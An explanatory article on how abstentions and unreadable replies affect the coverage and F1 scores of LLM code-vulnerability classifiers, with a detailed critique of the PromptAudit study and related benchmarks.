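# Abstention and coverage in LLM classifiers for security auditing

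## What does it mean for a security classifier to give no verdict?

A vulnerability classifier is a program that reads source code and labels it SAFE or VULNERABLE. Security teams have long used static analysers, which check code against fixed rules without running it, to do this. Large language models (LLMs), which produce text in response to a written prompt, can also classify code. A team puts a function into a prompt, asks whether it contains a security flaw, and reads the label from the reply.

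Suppose a developer submits a C function that copies a visitor's username into a 64-byte block of memory using `strcpy`, a standard routine that copies the whole text without checking that it fits. A 500-character username would overwrite the memory next to the block, and attackers have used such overflows to take control of programs. The correct label is VULNERABLE, which prompts someone to fix the function, whereas a label of SAFE lets the flaw into the product. But the classifier may also reply without a label. It might break off a discussion of memory safety before reaching a conclusion, or say that the answer depends on how the rest of the program calls the function. The parser, which turns the model's free text into a label, then has neither answer to record. *PromptAudit* (Camarato, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2026), a study of how prompts change the behaviour of such classifiers, labels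 these replies UNKNOWN.

A *verdict* is a definite SAFE or VULNERABLE that the evaluation can read. An *abstention* is any case in which an input gets no verdict, whatever the cause. It need not be deliberate, so a reply that reaches the length limit before giving a verdict also counts.

### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

Evaluators score a classifier by running it on functions whose true status they know, then counting how many vulnerable and safe functions received each label. The table of these counts is called a confusion matrix. Here is an imaginary one for 100 functions, 20 of them vulnerable, where the classifier gave a verdict on every function.

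| | Classifier returns VULNERABLE | Classifier returns SAFE | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly vulnerable | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Truly safe | 8 | 72 | 80 |

The 14 vulnerabilities that the classifier found are true positives (TP), and the 6 that it passed as safe are false negatives (FN), or misses. The 8 safe functions that it flagged are false positives (FP), or false alarms, which leaves 72 true negatives (TN). Four standard scores come out of these counts:

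- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right: (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) = 86/100, or 86%.
- Precision is the share of flagged functions that really are vulnerable: TP / (TP + FP) = 14/22, or 64%.
- Recall is the share of vulnerable functions that the classifier flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 14/20, or 70%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here comes to 0.67.

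Accuracy is a poor guide when most code is safe. If 80 of 100 functions are safe, a program that labels them all SAFE would be 80% accurate and find no vulnerabilities. F1 is harder to inflate in this way because it is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. Flagging all 100 functions as vulnerable would give 100% recall and 20% precision, for an ordinary average of 60% but an F1 of only 33%.

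### Adding a column for no verdict

Now let the same classifier withhold its answer when it is unsure, and suppose it does so on 20 of the 100 functions.

| | VULNERABLE | SAFE | No verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly vulnerable | 10 | 2 | 8 | 20 |
| Truly safe | 4 | 64 | 12 | 80 |
| Total | 14 | 66 | 20 | 100 |

The abstention rate is the share of inputs that receive no verdict, here 20 of 100, or 20%. *Coverage* is the share that receive one, or one minus the abstention rate, here 80%. *Class-wise coverage* is coverage computed separately for each true class. In this table, the classifier gave verdicts on 12 of the 20 vulnerable functions (60%) and 68 of the 80 safe ones (85%), a difference that the overall 80% does not show.

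Many evaluations would now drop the unjudged functions and score the other 80.

| | Answers all 100 | Withholds 20, scored on the other 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86% | 92.5% |
| Precision | 64% | 71% |
| Recall | 70% | 83% |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Vulnerable functions found | 14 | 10 |

Every score rose, even though the classifier found four fewer vulnerabilities. Recall rose because it is now calculated over only the 12 vulnerable functions that received a verdict. Measured against all 20 vulnerable functions, recall fell from 70% to 50%.

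The classifier's accuracy rose because it picked out its doubtful cases fairly well. Of the 20 functions it declined to judge, it had previously judged 8 wrongly, an error rate of 40% compared with 14% overall. It also gave up 12 correct answers, 4 of which had identified real vulnerabilities. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can decline to predict, describes how a model can raise its accuracy by answering only its most confident cases, which reduces its coverage.

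Real tools can show a much wider gap. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan et al., 2026) tested ModelScan, an open-source scanner that looks for malicious code in the files used to share trained AI models. On a synthetic test set, every definite judgment was correct, which gave ModelScan 100% precision, recall and F1. But it reached a definite judgment on only 67 of the 135 groups of files with known status, or 49.6%. Coverage falls to 46.2% if the total includes ten more groups, made up of damaged files whose status the researchers deliberately left open. A coverage figure therefore needs to be reported with its denominator.

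### Misses, false alarms and code that nobody judged

All the scores above count false alarms and misses equally, but in a code review the two have different consequences. After a false alarm, a reviewer spends perhaps half an hour checking the function and finding nothing wrong. After a miss, the flawed function ships, and the harm depends on who finds the flaw first and what the program protects. Camarato and colleagues likewise say that a miss may let exploitable code proceed undetected, whereas a false alarm adds to the reviewer's workload but introduces no risk.

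Many false alarms can cause misses, even though a single false alarm does much less harm than a single miss. Suppose the first classifier, which has 70% recall and flags one in ten safe functions, classifies 10,000 functions, of which 100 are vulnerable. It flags 70 vulnerable functions and 990 safe ones. A reviewer who has seen fourteen false alarms for every real vulnerability may start to skim and miss some of the 70.

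The effect of an abstention depends on how the development pipeline handles it. Many pipelines can block a change automatically when a check fails. If the pipeline blocks only functions labeled VULNERABLE, it ships UNKNOWN functions along with SAFE ones, which engineers call failing open. The imaginary classifier wrongly passed 6 vulnerable functions when it answered everything. When it may abstain, it wrongly passes 2 and leaves 8 other vulnerable functions unjudged, so 10 reach the product under this policy. A pipeline that ships only functions labeled SAFE fails closed, so it blocks UNKNOWN functions too. It holds up 34 functions, the 14 that the classifier flagged and the 20 it did not judge.

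Holding up a function helps only if a person or tool, called the *fallback*, then examines it. Camarato and colleagues point out that without a fallback, code that gets no verdict is effectively unreviewed. A fallback that examined all 20 unjudged functions and made no mistakes would bring the total of vulnerabilities found to 18, compared with 14 for the classifier that always answers. If it caught only half of the 8 vulnerable functions, the total would be 14, the same as for the classifier that always answers, despite 20 extra reviews. With no fallback, the total stays at 10.

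Even when nobody acts on an abstention, it has one advantage over a miss, which is that it can be found later. A team can search last month's records for UNKNOWN and send those functions to a reviewer, whereas a wrong SAFE looks the same in the log as a correct one.

### Other things that people call coverage

Software engineers mostly use "coverage" to mean test coverage, the share of a program's code that runs when its tests run. For example, 90% line coverage means the tests ran nine lines in ten. Test coverage is unrelated to whether a classifier gives a verdict, so a function can have full test coverage and no verdict, or the reverse.

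In statistics, coverage can also refer to a guarantee about sets of labels. Conformal prediction returns a set of possible labels instead of a single one, and guarantees that the set contains the true label at least a chosen share of the time, such as 90%, provided that new inputs resemble the data used to set its threshold. That share is the coverage. For the `strcpy` function, the method might return {SAFE, VULNERABLE}. This set certainly contains the true label, so it counts as a success for conformal coverage, but it gives no verdict to a code reviewer who needs one label. *Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees* combines this kind of coverage with abstention, as its models pass difficult medical cases to a clinician.

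Scanner research also uses "coverage" in a weaker sense. Lan and colleagues report "non-N/A coverage", the share of inputs that a scanner does not reject as inapplicable. ModelScan scored 100% because it rejected none, but it left more than half of its analyses unfinished.

### Where the idea comes from

Engineers first met the problem in machines that read print. In *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957), C. K. Chow considered how a machine should read numerals in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. Worn print and electrical noise make some characters ambiguous. A simple machine scores the signal against every known character and picks the best match. If the second-best score is too close to the best, it gives no answer. Engineers called this the reject option.

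Chow assigned each outcome a penalty, highest for an error, lower for a reject and lowest for a right answer. The penalty for an error was usually far higher than for a reject, because undetected errors were the most serious worry in designing such a machine. Different errors could also have different penalties. Reading a four as an asterisk might do less harm than reading it as a nine, presumably because a nine still gives a plausible amount. Misses and false alarms in code review also differ in how much harm they do.

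In a second paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), Chow derived how errors and rejects trade off under the best possible rule for rejecting. Rejects seldom remove errors one for one, because every reject option also discards some answers that would have been right, like the 12 in the imaginary table. Chow also noted that someone has to inspect a machine's output by hand to find its errors, but the machine can count its own rejects. Similarly, a team can measure coverage on its own unlabelled code, but it has to know which functions are really vulnerable to measure accuracy, recall or class-wise coverage.

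In these early systems, a person was available to handle rejects. Chow's rejected characters went for a rescan or manual inspection. Two decades later, Garris and Wilson (1992), in *Reject Mechanisms for Massively Parallel Neural Network Character Recognition Systems*, compared two ways of rejecting doubtful characters in a handprint reader at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A human transcriber was to resolve whatever the system rejected. They acknowledged that each reject added to the manual typing the machine was supposed to reduce.

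The modern vocabulary comes from El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. They describe a selective classifier as a pair of functions: f assigns a label to an input, and g decides whether to give it out. In the simplest case g(x) is 1 when the classifier answers on input x and 0 when it rejects. Two quantities then describe the pair:

- coverage = E[g(X)], the average of g over the inputs;
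- risk = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / coverage, the average loss ℓ on the inputs that the classifier accepts, where Y is the true label.

If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, this risk is the error rate among answered inputs, often called *selective risk*. The imaginary classifier made 6 errors in 80 answers, so its selective risk is 7.5% at 80% coverage, against 14% at full coverage. El-Yaniv and Wiener named the relation between selective risk and coverage the risk-coverage trade-off, and a plot of it is a risk-coverage curve. A low error rate means little without the coverage because, as they also noted, a classifier that rejects every input trivially achieves zero risk.

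Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied the idea to deep networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. Their method lets a user set a tolerable level of risk, then rejects as many inputs as needed to meet that level with high probability. Work on language models has adopted this framework. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the research from Chow through El-Yaniv and Wiener to current work on LLM abstention, and *Trust but Verify* (2026) measures a model's precision at a given coverage alongside its accuracy when it answers everything.

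The machine-learning concept of abstention fits code review imperfectly. Hendrickx and colleagues give two reasons for a model to reject an input. One is ambiguity, where the available information cannot settle the answer, as with a function whose safety depends on callers that the model never sees. The other is novelty, where the input is too unlike the training data, as code in an obscure programming language might be. In both cases, the system has estimated that a mistake is likely. An LLM's verdict can also be lost because the reply put the label on the wrong line, and the coverage formula counts this as an abstention too. In that case, there is no particular reason to expect that the lost verdict was wrong.

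## How often do language models give no verdict on code, and why?

How often a language model gives no verdict on code depends on the model, the prompt and the program that reads the replies. In PromptAudit, a study by Camarato and colleagues, one model gave a readable verdict on all 6,074 code samples under each of four prompts. Another model, under a fifth prompt, gave no readable verdict on three-quarters of the samples. Recent frontier models nearly always give a verdict on a single function if they have enough room to finish their replies. Where researchers have traced missing verdicts to a cause, it is often mundane, such as a reply cut off at the length limit or a label in bold type that the parser did not recognise.

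### The PromptAudit experiment

Camarato and colleagues varied only the prompt, to isolate its effect. They took their code from CVEfixes, a public collection that links known vulnerabilities in the CVE catalogue to the code changes that fixed them. A random sample of 1,000 CVEs from 1999 to 2024 gave them 6,074 code samples in 16 programming languages. They labelled the code from before each fix VULNERABLE and the code from after it SAFE, with 3,037 samples in each class.

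The models tested were Mistral, Gemma, CodeLlama, Falcon and DeepSeek-Coder, all open models of about 7 billion parameters that run on a local machine. The temperature, which controls how random a reply is, was 0.2, so the models stayed close to their most likely answer. Each reply was limited to 250 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 190 English words.

The five prompt templates correspond to common prompting strategies:

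- Zero-shot gives only the task, with a request to keep any explanation brief.
- Few-shot adds labelled examples, such as a function that copies a message without checking its length, followed by the patched version.
- Chain-of-thought tells the model to work step by step through matters such as untrusted input, validation and memory safety.
- Adaptive chain-of-thought tells the model to do this only for complicated code, such as code with pointer arithmetic, and to be brief otherwise.
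- Self-consistency sends the adaptive prompt five times and takes the majority label.

Every template allows only two answers, SAFE and VULNERABLE, and neither can indicate that a verdict would require seeing the rest of the program. Camarato and colleagues acknowledge that some abstentions may still reflect real doubt, but the experiment cannot distinguish these from replies that gave a verdict in the wrong format.

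### From reply to verdict

In the main experiment, the model had to put SAFE or VULNERABLE alone on the first line and could add an explanation from the second line on. Camarato and colleagues call this format verdict-first. Language models write text in order, so any visible reasoning came after the label and could not change it. Chain-of-thought, by contrast, usually means reasoning before answering.

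The parser then looked for the label in three steps, moving to the next only if the previous one failed. It first checked whether the first line held exactly one of the two words, ignoring punctuation. Next it searched the reply, from the bottom up, for a line in a standard form such as "Final answer: SAFE" or "The code is VULNERABLE". Finally, it searched the whole reply for words and phrases that suggested either label, including "unsafe", "exploitable", "secure" and "no vulnerabilities". If it found evidence for both labels or neither, it recorded UNKNOWN.

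Here is how those rules would treat some imaginary replies about the `strcpy` function.

| Reply | Where the parser finds a label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "VULNERABLE", with an explanation on the next line | First line | VULNERABLE |
| "Classification: VULNERABLE" | Standard phrase | VULNERABLE |
| "An attacker could overflow this vulnerable buffer." | Keyword search | VULNERABLE |
| "This call is vulnerable. Use a safe copy function instead." | Nowhere, as the keywords conflict | UNKNOWN |
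| "The function copies a username into a 64-byte buffer." | Nowhere, as there are no keywords | UNKNOWN |

A human reader would easily understand that the reply recommending a safe copy function identifies a flaw and suggests a sensible fix. Keyword matching finds no verdict in it because it contains both "vulnerable" and "safe". Helpful replies may be especially prone to this, because good security advice tends to mention the safe alternative.

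The keyword search can also turn an unreadable reply into a wrong verdict. The parser in Camarato and colleagues' appendix has rules for "not safe" and "not vulnerable" but none for "not secure", so it may label a reply that says "not secure" as SAFE. A stricter parser would abstain more often and make fewer such mistakes. Camarato and colleagues built two stricter versions for comparison but do not report how these change the abstention rate.

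### How often the verdict went missing

The abstention rates over all 6,074 samples were as follows.

| Model | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Chain-of-thought | Adaptive | Self-consistency | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 1.25% | 14.32% | 1.12% | 0.54% | 60.96% | 15.64% |
| Mistral | 0.71% | 1.51% | 0.08% | 0.25% | 51.07% | 10.72% |
| Gemma | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 39.15% | 7.83% |
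| Falcon | 31.66% | 27.99% | 27.49% | 48.19% | 75.96% | 42.26% |
| CodeLlama | 5.47% | 11.90% | 7.70% | 4.48% | 49.00% | 15.71% |
| Mean | 7.82% | 11.15% | 7.28% | 10.69% | 55.23% | |

For the four templates that use a single reply, the mean rate of missing verdicts runs from about 7% to 11%, mostly because of Falcon. Without Falcon, the mean is 1.9% for zero-shot, 6.9% for few-shot, 2.2% for chain-of-thought and 1.3% for adaptive chain-of-thought. A team would lose no verdicts with Gemma and a quarter to a half of them with Falcon, so the overall means are a poor estimate for either model.

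Camarato and colleagues attribute Falcon's average abstention rate of 42.26% to poor instruction-following, which produced replies that the parser could not resolve. Falcon gave no verdict on nearly a third of samples even with the simplest prompt, which supports their explanation. But they did not sort the unreadable replies into rambling answers, conflicting signals and refusals. Without that breakdown, it is hard to explain why the few-shot examples raised abstention for DeepSeek-Coder and CodeLlama but left Gemma's at zero.

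### Full coverage with most vulnerabilities missed

Four of the five models gave a verdict on more than 95% of samples under adaptive chain-of-thought. Most of them also missed far more vulnerabilities than under ordinary chain-of-thought.

| Model | Recall, chain-of-thought | Recall, adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 0.685 | 0.279 |
| Falcon | 0.541 | 0.223 |
| Mistral | 0.423 | 0.280 |
| Gemma | 0.420 | 0.057 |
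| DeepSeek-Coder | 0.227 | 0.226 |

Part of Falcon's loss of recall came from abstention, which rose from 27% to 48%. The other models that lost recall still gave verdicts, but they labelled vulnerable code SAFE. The clearest example is Gemma, which found 1,275 of the 3,037 vulnerable samples under chain-of-thought but only 172 under the adaptive version, where it labelled 5,725 of the 6,074 samples SAFE. Its coverage was 100% both times. A pipeline that holds back code without a verdict would stop the samples for which Falcon gave unreadable replies, but would pass the vulnerable samples that Gemma missed.

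Camarato and colleagues suggest that the models take the instruction to reason selectively as a cue to answer SAFE unless the evidence is strong. They compare choosing a prompt to moving a decision threshold, and the precision figures fit that comparison. Precision was between 0.487 and 0.531 in 23 of the 25 combinations of model and template. Half of the samples are vulnerable, so flagging code at random would give a precision of about 0.5. The prompts with higher recall therefore achieved it largely by flagging more code overall, both vulnerable and safe.

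When these models do answer, they can barely tell vulnerable code from patched code, and the parser discards replies because of their wording. There is therefore little reason to think that the samples without verdicts are the harder ones.

### Putting the verdict last

To test whether the label's position matters, Camarato and colleagues repeated the experiment on 1,232 of the samples in two formats: verdict-first, as before, and verdict-last, in which the model explained first and put the label alone on the final line. Mean abstention was 9.2% with the verdict first and 32.6% with the verdict last, and abstention rose in all 25 combinations. Mistral's abstention under chain-of-thought rose from 0.2% to 50.0%.

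The 250-token limit is a likely cause of missing verdicts. A model that explains first may run out of tokens before it reaches the label, whereas a model that follows the instructions in the verdict-first format gives the label within the first few tokens. This is an inference, because Camarato and colleagues do not report how many replies hit the limit.

Their own figures suggest that the limit explains at most part of the rise. If long explanations were reaching the limit before the label appeared, the rise should be much smaller for the zero-shot template, which asks for a brief explanation, than for chain-of-thought. Averaged over the five models, abstention rose from 10.0% to 30.2% for zero-shot and from 8.9% to 33.5% for chain-of-thought. The difference is in the expected direction but small. However, the models may not have kept their zero-shot explanations brief.

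The parser is another possible explanation. Suppose a model ignores the format and writes VULNERABLE on the first line, then recommends a safe copy function. Under verdict-first, the parser accepts the label at once. Under verdict-last, it checks the final line of the same reply and finds no label. Its search for standard phrases misses a bare "VULNERABLE" because every pattern requires introductory words. Its keyword search then finds both "vulnerable" and "safe", so the result is UNKNOWN even if the reply never reached the token limit. Measuring how often each explanation applies would require the raw replies.

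### Replies that run out of tokens

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) measured the effect of a token limit directly, and on much stronger models. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, they asked models to judge functions from before and after a security fix and to put the verdict on the first line. When replies were limited to 1,024 tokens, GPT-5.2 gave no verdict line in 19.3% of cases. That share fell to 0.6% at 4,096 tokens and to zero at 32,768. DeepSeek-R1 still gave no verdict line in 11.0% of cases at 4,096 tokens and in 0.6% at 32,768.

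The prompt asked for the verdict first, which should have kept the token limit from cutting it off. This probably failed because both models are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before writing the answer, and that reasoning counts toward the same limit. A verdict-first format therefore protects reasoning models much less than models that answer at once. The 1,024-token limit comes from the released configuration of PrimeVul, a widely used vulnerability benchmark, so anyone who ran GPT-5.2 with that configuration unchanged could lose about a fifth of its replies and wrongly attribute the loss to the model.

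*RustMizan* (2026), a benchmark of memory-safety flaws in the programming language Rust, required a longer answer in JSON, a standard data format, with an explanation, a verdict, the type of flaw, and the functions and lines affected. It tested four models on 173 versions of vulnerable and patched programs, first in a single call and then as agents that could run commands and explore the code.

| Model | Unreadable answers, single call | Unreadable answers, agent |
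|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.8% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.2% | 0.6% |
| GPT 5.4 | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 1.7% | 9.8% |

In the single calls, Claude used up its output allowance on a long preamble, and Gemini's reply usually broke off partway through its explanation. The example answers in the prompt put the explanation before the verdict, so a reply cut off during the explanation had no verdict. The inference about PromptAudit assumes this same weakness in a verdict-last format.

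The agents lost their answers in other ways. In 20 runs, Gemini wrote its answer in the conversation but never created the file that the task required. A person could still recover these answers by reading the conversation. Qwen ran out of permitted messages in 16 runs, which left no answer to recover.

*From Lab to Reality* (2025) gives less direct evidence for the same conclusion. It tested four open models on functions from Linux and Chromium, asking for a one-word label in JSON with a limit of 384 tokens. It computed F1 first on the readable replies alone, then with every unreadable reply counted as an error. The two scores were almost identical for DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite and Mistral Small. Under chain-of-thought, however, F1 fell from 8.2% to 3.0% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and from 5.7% to 1.4% for Qwen3-30B, so unreadable replies must have been common there. Qwen2.5-Coder's score also fell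 under zero-shot, from 5.5% to 3.7%, and length cannot easily explain that drop because the prompt called for a JSON object of only a few tokens.

### Can five votes fail to produce a majority?

PromptAudit reports that self-consistency left 55.23% of samples without a verdict. Camarato and colleagues explain that an uncertain model's replies often split between SAFE and VULNERABLE, so that no label wins a majority. This can't be the complete explanation, because with five votes and two labels, one label must get at least three votes if the parser can read all five. A sample can end up with no verdict (UNKNOWN) only if at least one vote is unreadable. One unreadable vote is enough if the other four split evenly, two are enough if the other three disagree, and three are always enough.

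The same arithmetic applies in other studies. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) used five AI judges to sort 3,133 prompts into those that request working malicious code and those that request security knowledge. The researchers created a category for prompts with no three-vote majority, which could result from a near-even split combined with errors from two judges, in their example, but no prompt fell into it. Cichoń and Dmitruk took the majority of three replies per function at a temperature of 0.7, where replies vary more than at PromptAudit's 0.2. For Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3, none of 1,000 function pairs was unreadable or tied.

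PromptAudit's abstentions require many unreadable votes, but its single-reply results do not show many unreadable replies. Gemma's votes produced no majority on 2,378 samples, so at least 2,378 of its 30,370 votes (7.8%) must have been unreadable. Yet when Gemma answered the same adaptive chain-of-thought template once per sample, the parser read all 6,074 replies.

The format test makes the problem plainer still, because it included self-consistency with the verdict first, the same nominal set-up as the main experiment.

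| Model | All samples, one reply | All samples, five votes | Subset, one reply | Subset, five votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 0.54% | 60.96% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral | 0.25% | 51.07% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemma | 0.00% | 39.15% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| CodeLlama | 4.48% | 49.00% | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| Falcon | 48.19% | 75.96% | 32.1% | 33.0% |

Voting changed almost nothing on the subset, as expected at a low temperature, where the five replies are nearly the same. On the full set, voting appears to have removed about two-fifths to three-fifths of the verdicts that each model gave when it replied once. Chance cannot explain the difference between the two sets, because at the main experiment's rate DeepSeek-Coder would have left about 750 of the subset's 1,232 samples without a verdict, and it left none.

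Camarato and colleagues do not mention this discrepancy. They cite the format test as support for their main results, although in that test self-consistency no longer reduces coverage for four of the five models. The two experiments may have run on different versions of the software, since they refer to an "updated framework" and describe the main study's configuration as one that "corresponds most closely to" verdict-first with the full parser. Failed requests that counted as empty votes, or a fault in the vote counting, would also produce this pattern. All of this is conjecture, and settling the question would require the raw votes.

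Until someone repeats the experiment, the 55.23% figure is weak evidence about self-consistency. The rates for single replies look more reliable because they were similar in both experiments. The mean rates in the subset were 10.0% for zero-shot, 11.6% for few-shot, 8.9% for chain-of-thought and 7.8% for adaptive chain-of-thought, all within about three points of those in the main table.

The fall in recall under adaptive chain-of-thought holds only in part on the subset. Camarato and colleagues report F1 rather than recall for the subset, but with precision near 0.5, F1 rises and falls with recall. Gemma's F1 dropped from 0.523 under chain-of-thought to 0.031 under the adaptive version, and Mistral's from 0.575 to 0.223, so the effect holds for these models. CodeLlama's F1 rose from 0.605 to 0.633, whereas in the main experiment it had fallen from 0.574 to 0.356.

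### How far the results carry

Camarato and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They used one template for each strategy, so a different chain-of-thought prompt might give different rates. They ran each combination once, with a fixed random seed, and give no margins of error. The labels come from commits, and a commit that fixes a vulnerability often changes other code too, or fixes a flaw that exists only because of how other parts of the program behave. Some samples labelled VULNERABLE may therefore be harmless on their own. Wrong labels would distort the recall figures but not the abstention rates.

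The most serious limit of PromptAudit is that its five models are all small and were old by 2026. Small size alone does not cause high abstention, however. Cichoń and Dmitruk also tested 61 open models of 1.5 to 36 billion parameters, most of them with a limit of 32,768 tokens. For 57 of them, fewer than 5% of replies lacked a verdict line. The line was missing from 1.2% of replies from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, which is about as large as the PromptAudit models. Falcon looks like an outlier even among small models.

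### Newer models and the parsers that read them

With a limit of 32,768 tokens per reply, the frontier models in Cichoń and Dmitruk's main test always gave a verdict. DeepSeek-R1 lost or tied 1% of pairs and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 6.3%, and V4-Flash used up even this limit in 10% of its replies. Near-perfect coverage did not mean good judgment, since GPT-5.2 returned VULNERABLE for both the flawed function and its patched version in 82% of pairs.

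For the exceptions among the 61 open models, the parser missed verdicts that the models had clearly stated. Comparing these models on coverage alone would therefore have measured differences in formatting. Ministral-3-8B often put the verdict word in bold, but the parser expected the word straight after the colon and couldn't handle the asterisks that mark bold type, so it failed to read the verdict for 14.1% of functions. A version that accepted the asterisks read all but 0.5%. VulnLLM-R-7B, which was trained specifically to find vulnerabilities, wrote "Correct Answer: vulnerable" for 27% of functions because its training data used that format.

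*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) found a similar spread when it asked six models to fill in a structured record of their reasoning about a vulnerability. Five models each produced a well-formed record at least 97.2% of the time, while Nemotron's was unreadable on 25.4% of attempts. The widest gap comes from a study of multiple-choice questions outside security, *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), in which 0.18% of GPT-5's replies were in an invalid format, compared with 96.93% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. Such a high rate for a capable model probably reflects a systematic mismatch between how it writes answers and what the parser accepts.

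One remedy is to have a second language model read each reply and identify its conclusion. Cichoń and Dmitruk tried this with three open models as judges. When a reply had a verdict line, the judges typically agreed with it in 97% to 99.9% of cases. When VulnLLM-R-7B and other models had stated a conclusion in the wrong form, a judge could recover it.

Each judge read about 5,200 replies that had no verdict line, and reported that there was no verdict to recover for only 0.2% to 0.3% of them. When Cichoń and Dmitruk used Grok 4.3 as a judge, it returned "not vulnerable" for all 86 empty replies it received. This was literally correct, because they had asked whether the analysis concludes that the function contains a vulnerability, and an empty reply concludes nothing. But a pipeline that used the judge's answer as its verdict would have recorded all 86 empty replies as SAFE. A judge needs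 a third option for replies that reach no conclusion, and a simple check for empty replies should run before the judge does.

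## How should a missing verdict be counted?

The best way to count a missing verdict depends on whether unjudged code ships or goes to a reviewer. Researchers who test a classifier usually don't know how a team will deploy it, so they pick a convention, and that choice can decide which classifier looks better. In PromptAudit, Falcon's F1 is higher with self-consistency than with chain-of-thought if the calculation excludes unjudged samples, but much lower if each unjudged vulnerable sample counts as a miss.

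### One set of counts, several scores

Camarato and colleagues published full counts for all 25 combinations of model and prompt. Here are the counts for Falcon with two of the prompts, where NV and NS are the numbers of vulnerable and safe samples with no verdict.

| Prompt | TP | FN | NV | FP | TN | NS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 1,642 | 560 | 835 | 1,591 | 611 | 835 |
| Self-consistency | 655 | 92 | 2,290 | 611 | 102 | 2,324 |

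Each row adds up to 6,074 samples, 3,037 in each class. The missing verdicts under self-consistency may come from a fault in the experiment rather than from voting, but the scoring arithmetic is the same either way.

F1 simplifies to 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). Most conventions differ mainly in which of these counts, if any, they add NV and NS to.

| What to do with an abstention | Formula | Chain-of-thought | Self-consistency |
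|---|---|---|---|
| Drop it (answered-only F1) | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.604 | 0.651 |
| Count it as a miss if the code is vulnerable | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN + NV) | 0.524 | 0.304 |
| Read it as SAFE | Same F1 as the row above | 0.524 | 0.304 |
| Read it as VULNERABLE | 2(TP + NV) / (2(TP + NV) + FP + NS + FN) | 0.624 | 0.661 |
| Count it as an error in both classes | 2TP / (2TP + FP + NS + FN + NV) | 0.462 | 0.198 |
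| Credit only correct verdicts | (TP + TN) / all samples | 0.371 | 0.125 |
| Count misses, then multiply by coverage (effective F1) | F1 with abstentions as misses × coverage | 0.380 | 0.073 |

For chain-of-thought, answered-only F1 is 3,284 / 5,435, or 0.604. Adding the 835 unjudged vulnerable samples to the denominator lowers it to 3,284 / 6,270, or 0.524. Falcon gave a verdict on 4,404 of the 6,074 samples, so coverage is 72.5% and effective F1 is 0.524 × 0.725 = 0.380. For self-consistency, answered-only F1 is 1,310 / 2,013, or 0.651. Adding the unjudged vulnerable samples lowers it to 1,310 / 4,303, or 0.304, and multiplying by the coverage of 24.0% gives an effective F1 of 0.073.

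Counting abstentions as misses gives the same F1 as counting them as SAFE, because F1 ignores true negatives, but the accuracy differs. Counting them as SAFE turns 2,324 abstentions on safe code into correct answers. Falcon with self-consistency therefore scores 50.7% accuracy, although it gave a correct verdict on only 12.5% of samples.

When abstentions count as misses, F1 is also unaffected by abstentions on safe code, so a classifier could abstain on every safe function without lowering its score. That is reasonable for a tool that only lists the flaws it finds, as many static analysers do. It is a poor fit for a pipeline that sends every unjudged function to a reviewer, who would then spend most of the day on safe code in a typical project.

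### Why the ranking reverses

Self-consistency did not make Falcon noticeably better at telling vulnerable code from patched code. Its precision was 0.517, against 0.508 for chain-of-thought. But 87% of the verdicts it gave were VULNERABLE, up from 73%. When precision stays near one half, flagging more code raises recall with little loss of precision, so F1 goes up. Dropping the unjudged samples hides the drop in the number of vulnerable samples found, from 1,642 to 655.

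The same comparison for all five models gives three different results. Each cell below shows chain-of-thought first, then self-consistency.

| Model | Answered-only F1 | F1 with abstentions as misses | Effective F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 0.313 / 0.615 | 0.310 / 0.381 | 0.307 / 0.149 |
| Mistral | 0.465 / 0.615 | 0.465 / 0.434 | 0.465 / 0.212 |
| Gemma | 0.451 / 0.625 | 0.451 / 0.499 | 0.451 / 0.304 |
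| Falcon | 0.604 / 0.651 | 0.524 / 0.304 | 0.380 / 0.073 |
| CodeLlama | 0.593 / 0.647 | 0.574 / 0.484 | 0.530 / 0.247 |

Self-consistency improves answered-only F1 for all five models, F1 with abstentions counted as misses for two, and effective F1 for none. A researcher could therefore use the same replies to report that voting always, sometimes or never helps, depending on which F1 they use.

### Effective F1 counts some abstentions twice

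Camarato and colleagues use effective F1, which is F1 multiplied by coverage, as their main operational measure. Their F1 already counts an abstention on vulnerable code as a miss, and multiplying by coverage counts it a second time. An abstention on safe code counts only once, through coverage.

The imaginary classifier that withheld 20 verdicts shows the effect. Of 20 vulnerable functions, it found 10, labelled 2 SAFE and gave no verdict on 8. It also raised 4 false alarms. Its F1 with abstentions counted as misses is 20/34, or 0.588, and its coverage is 80%, so its effective F1 is 0.471. Suppose it had instead labelled those 8 vulnerable functions SAFE. F1 would stay at 0.588 because the abstentions already counted as misses, but coverage would rise to 88% and effective F1 to 0.518. The classifier would score higher with eight more wrong SAFE labels, even though abstentions are easier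 for a team to follow up because it can search its records for UNKNOWN.

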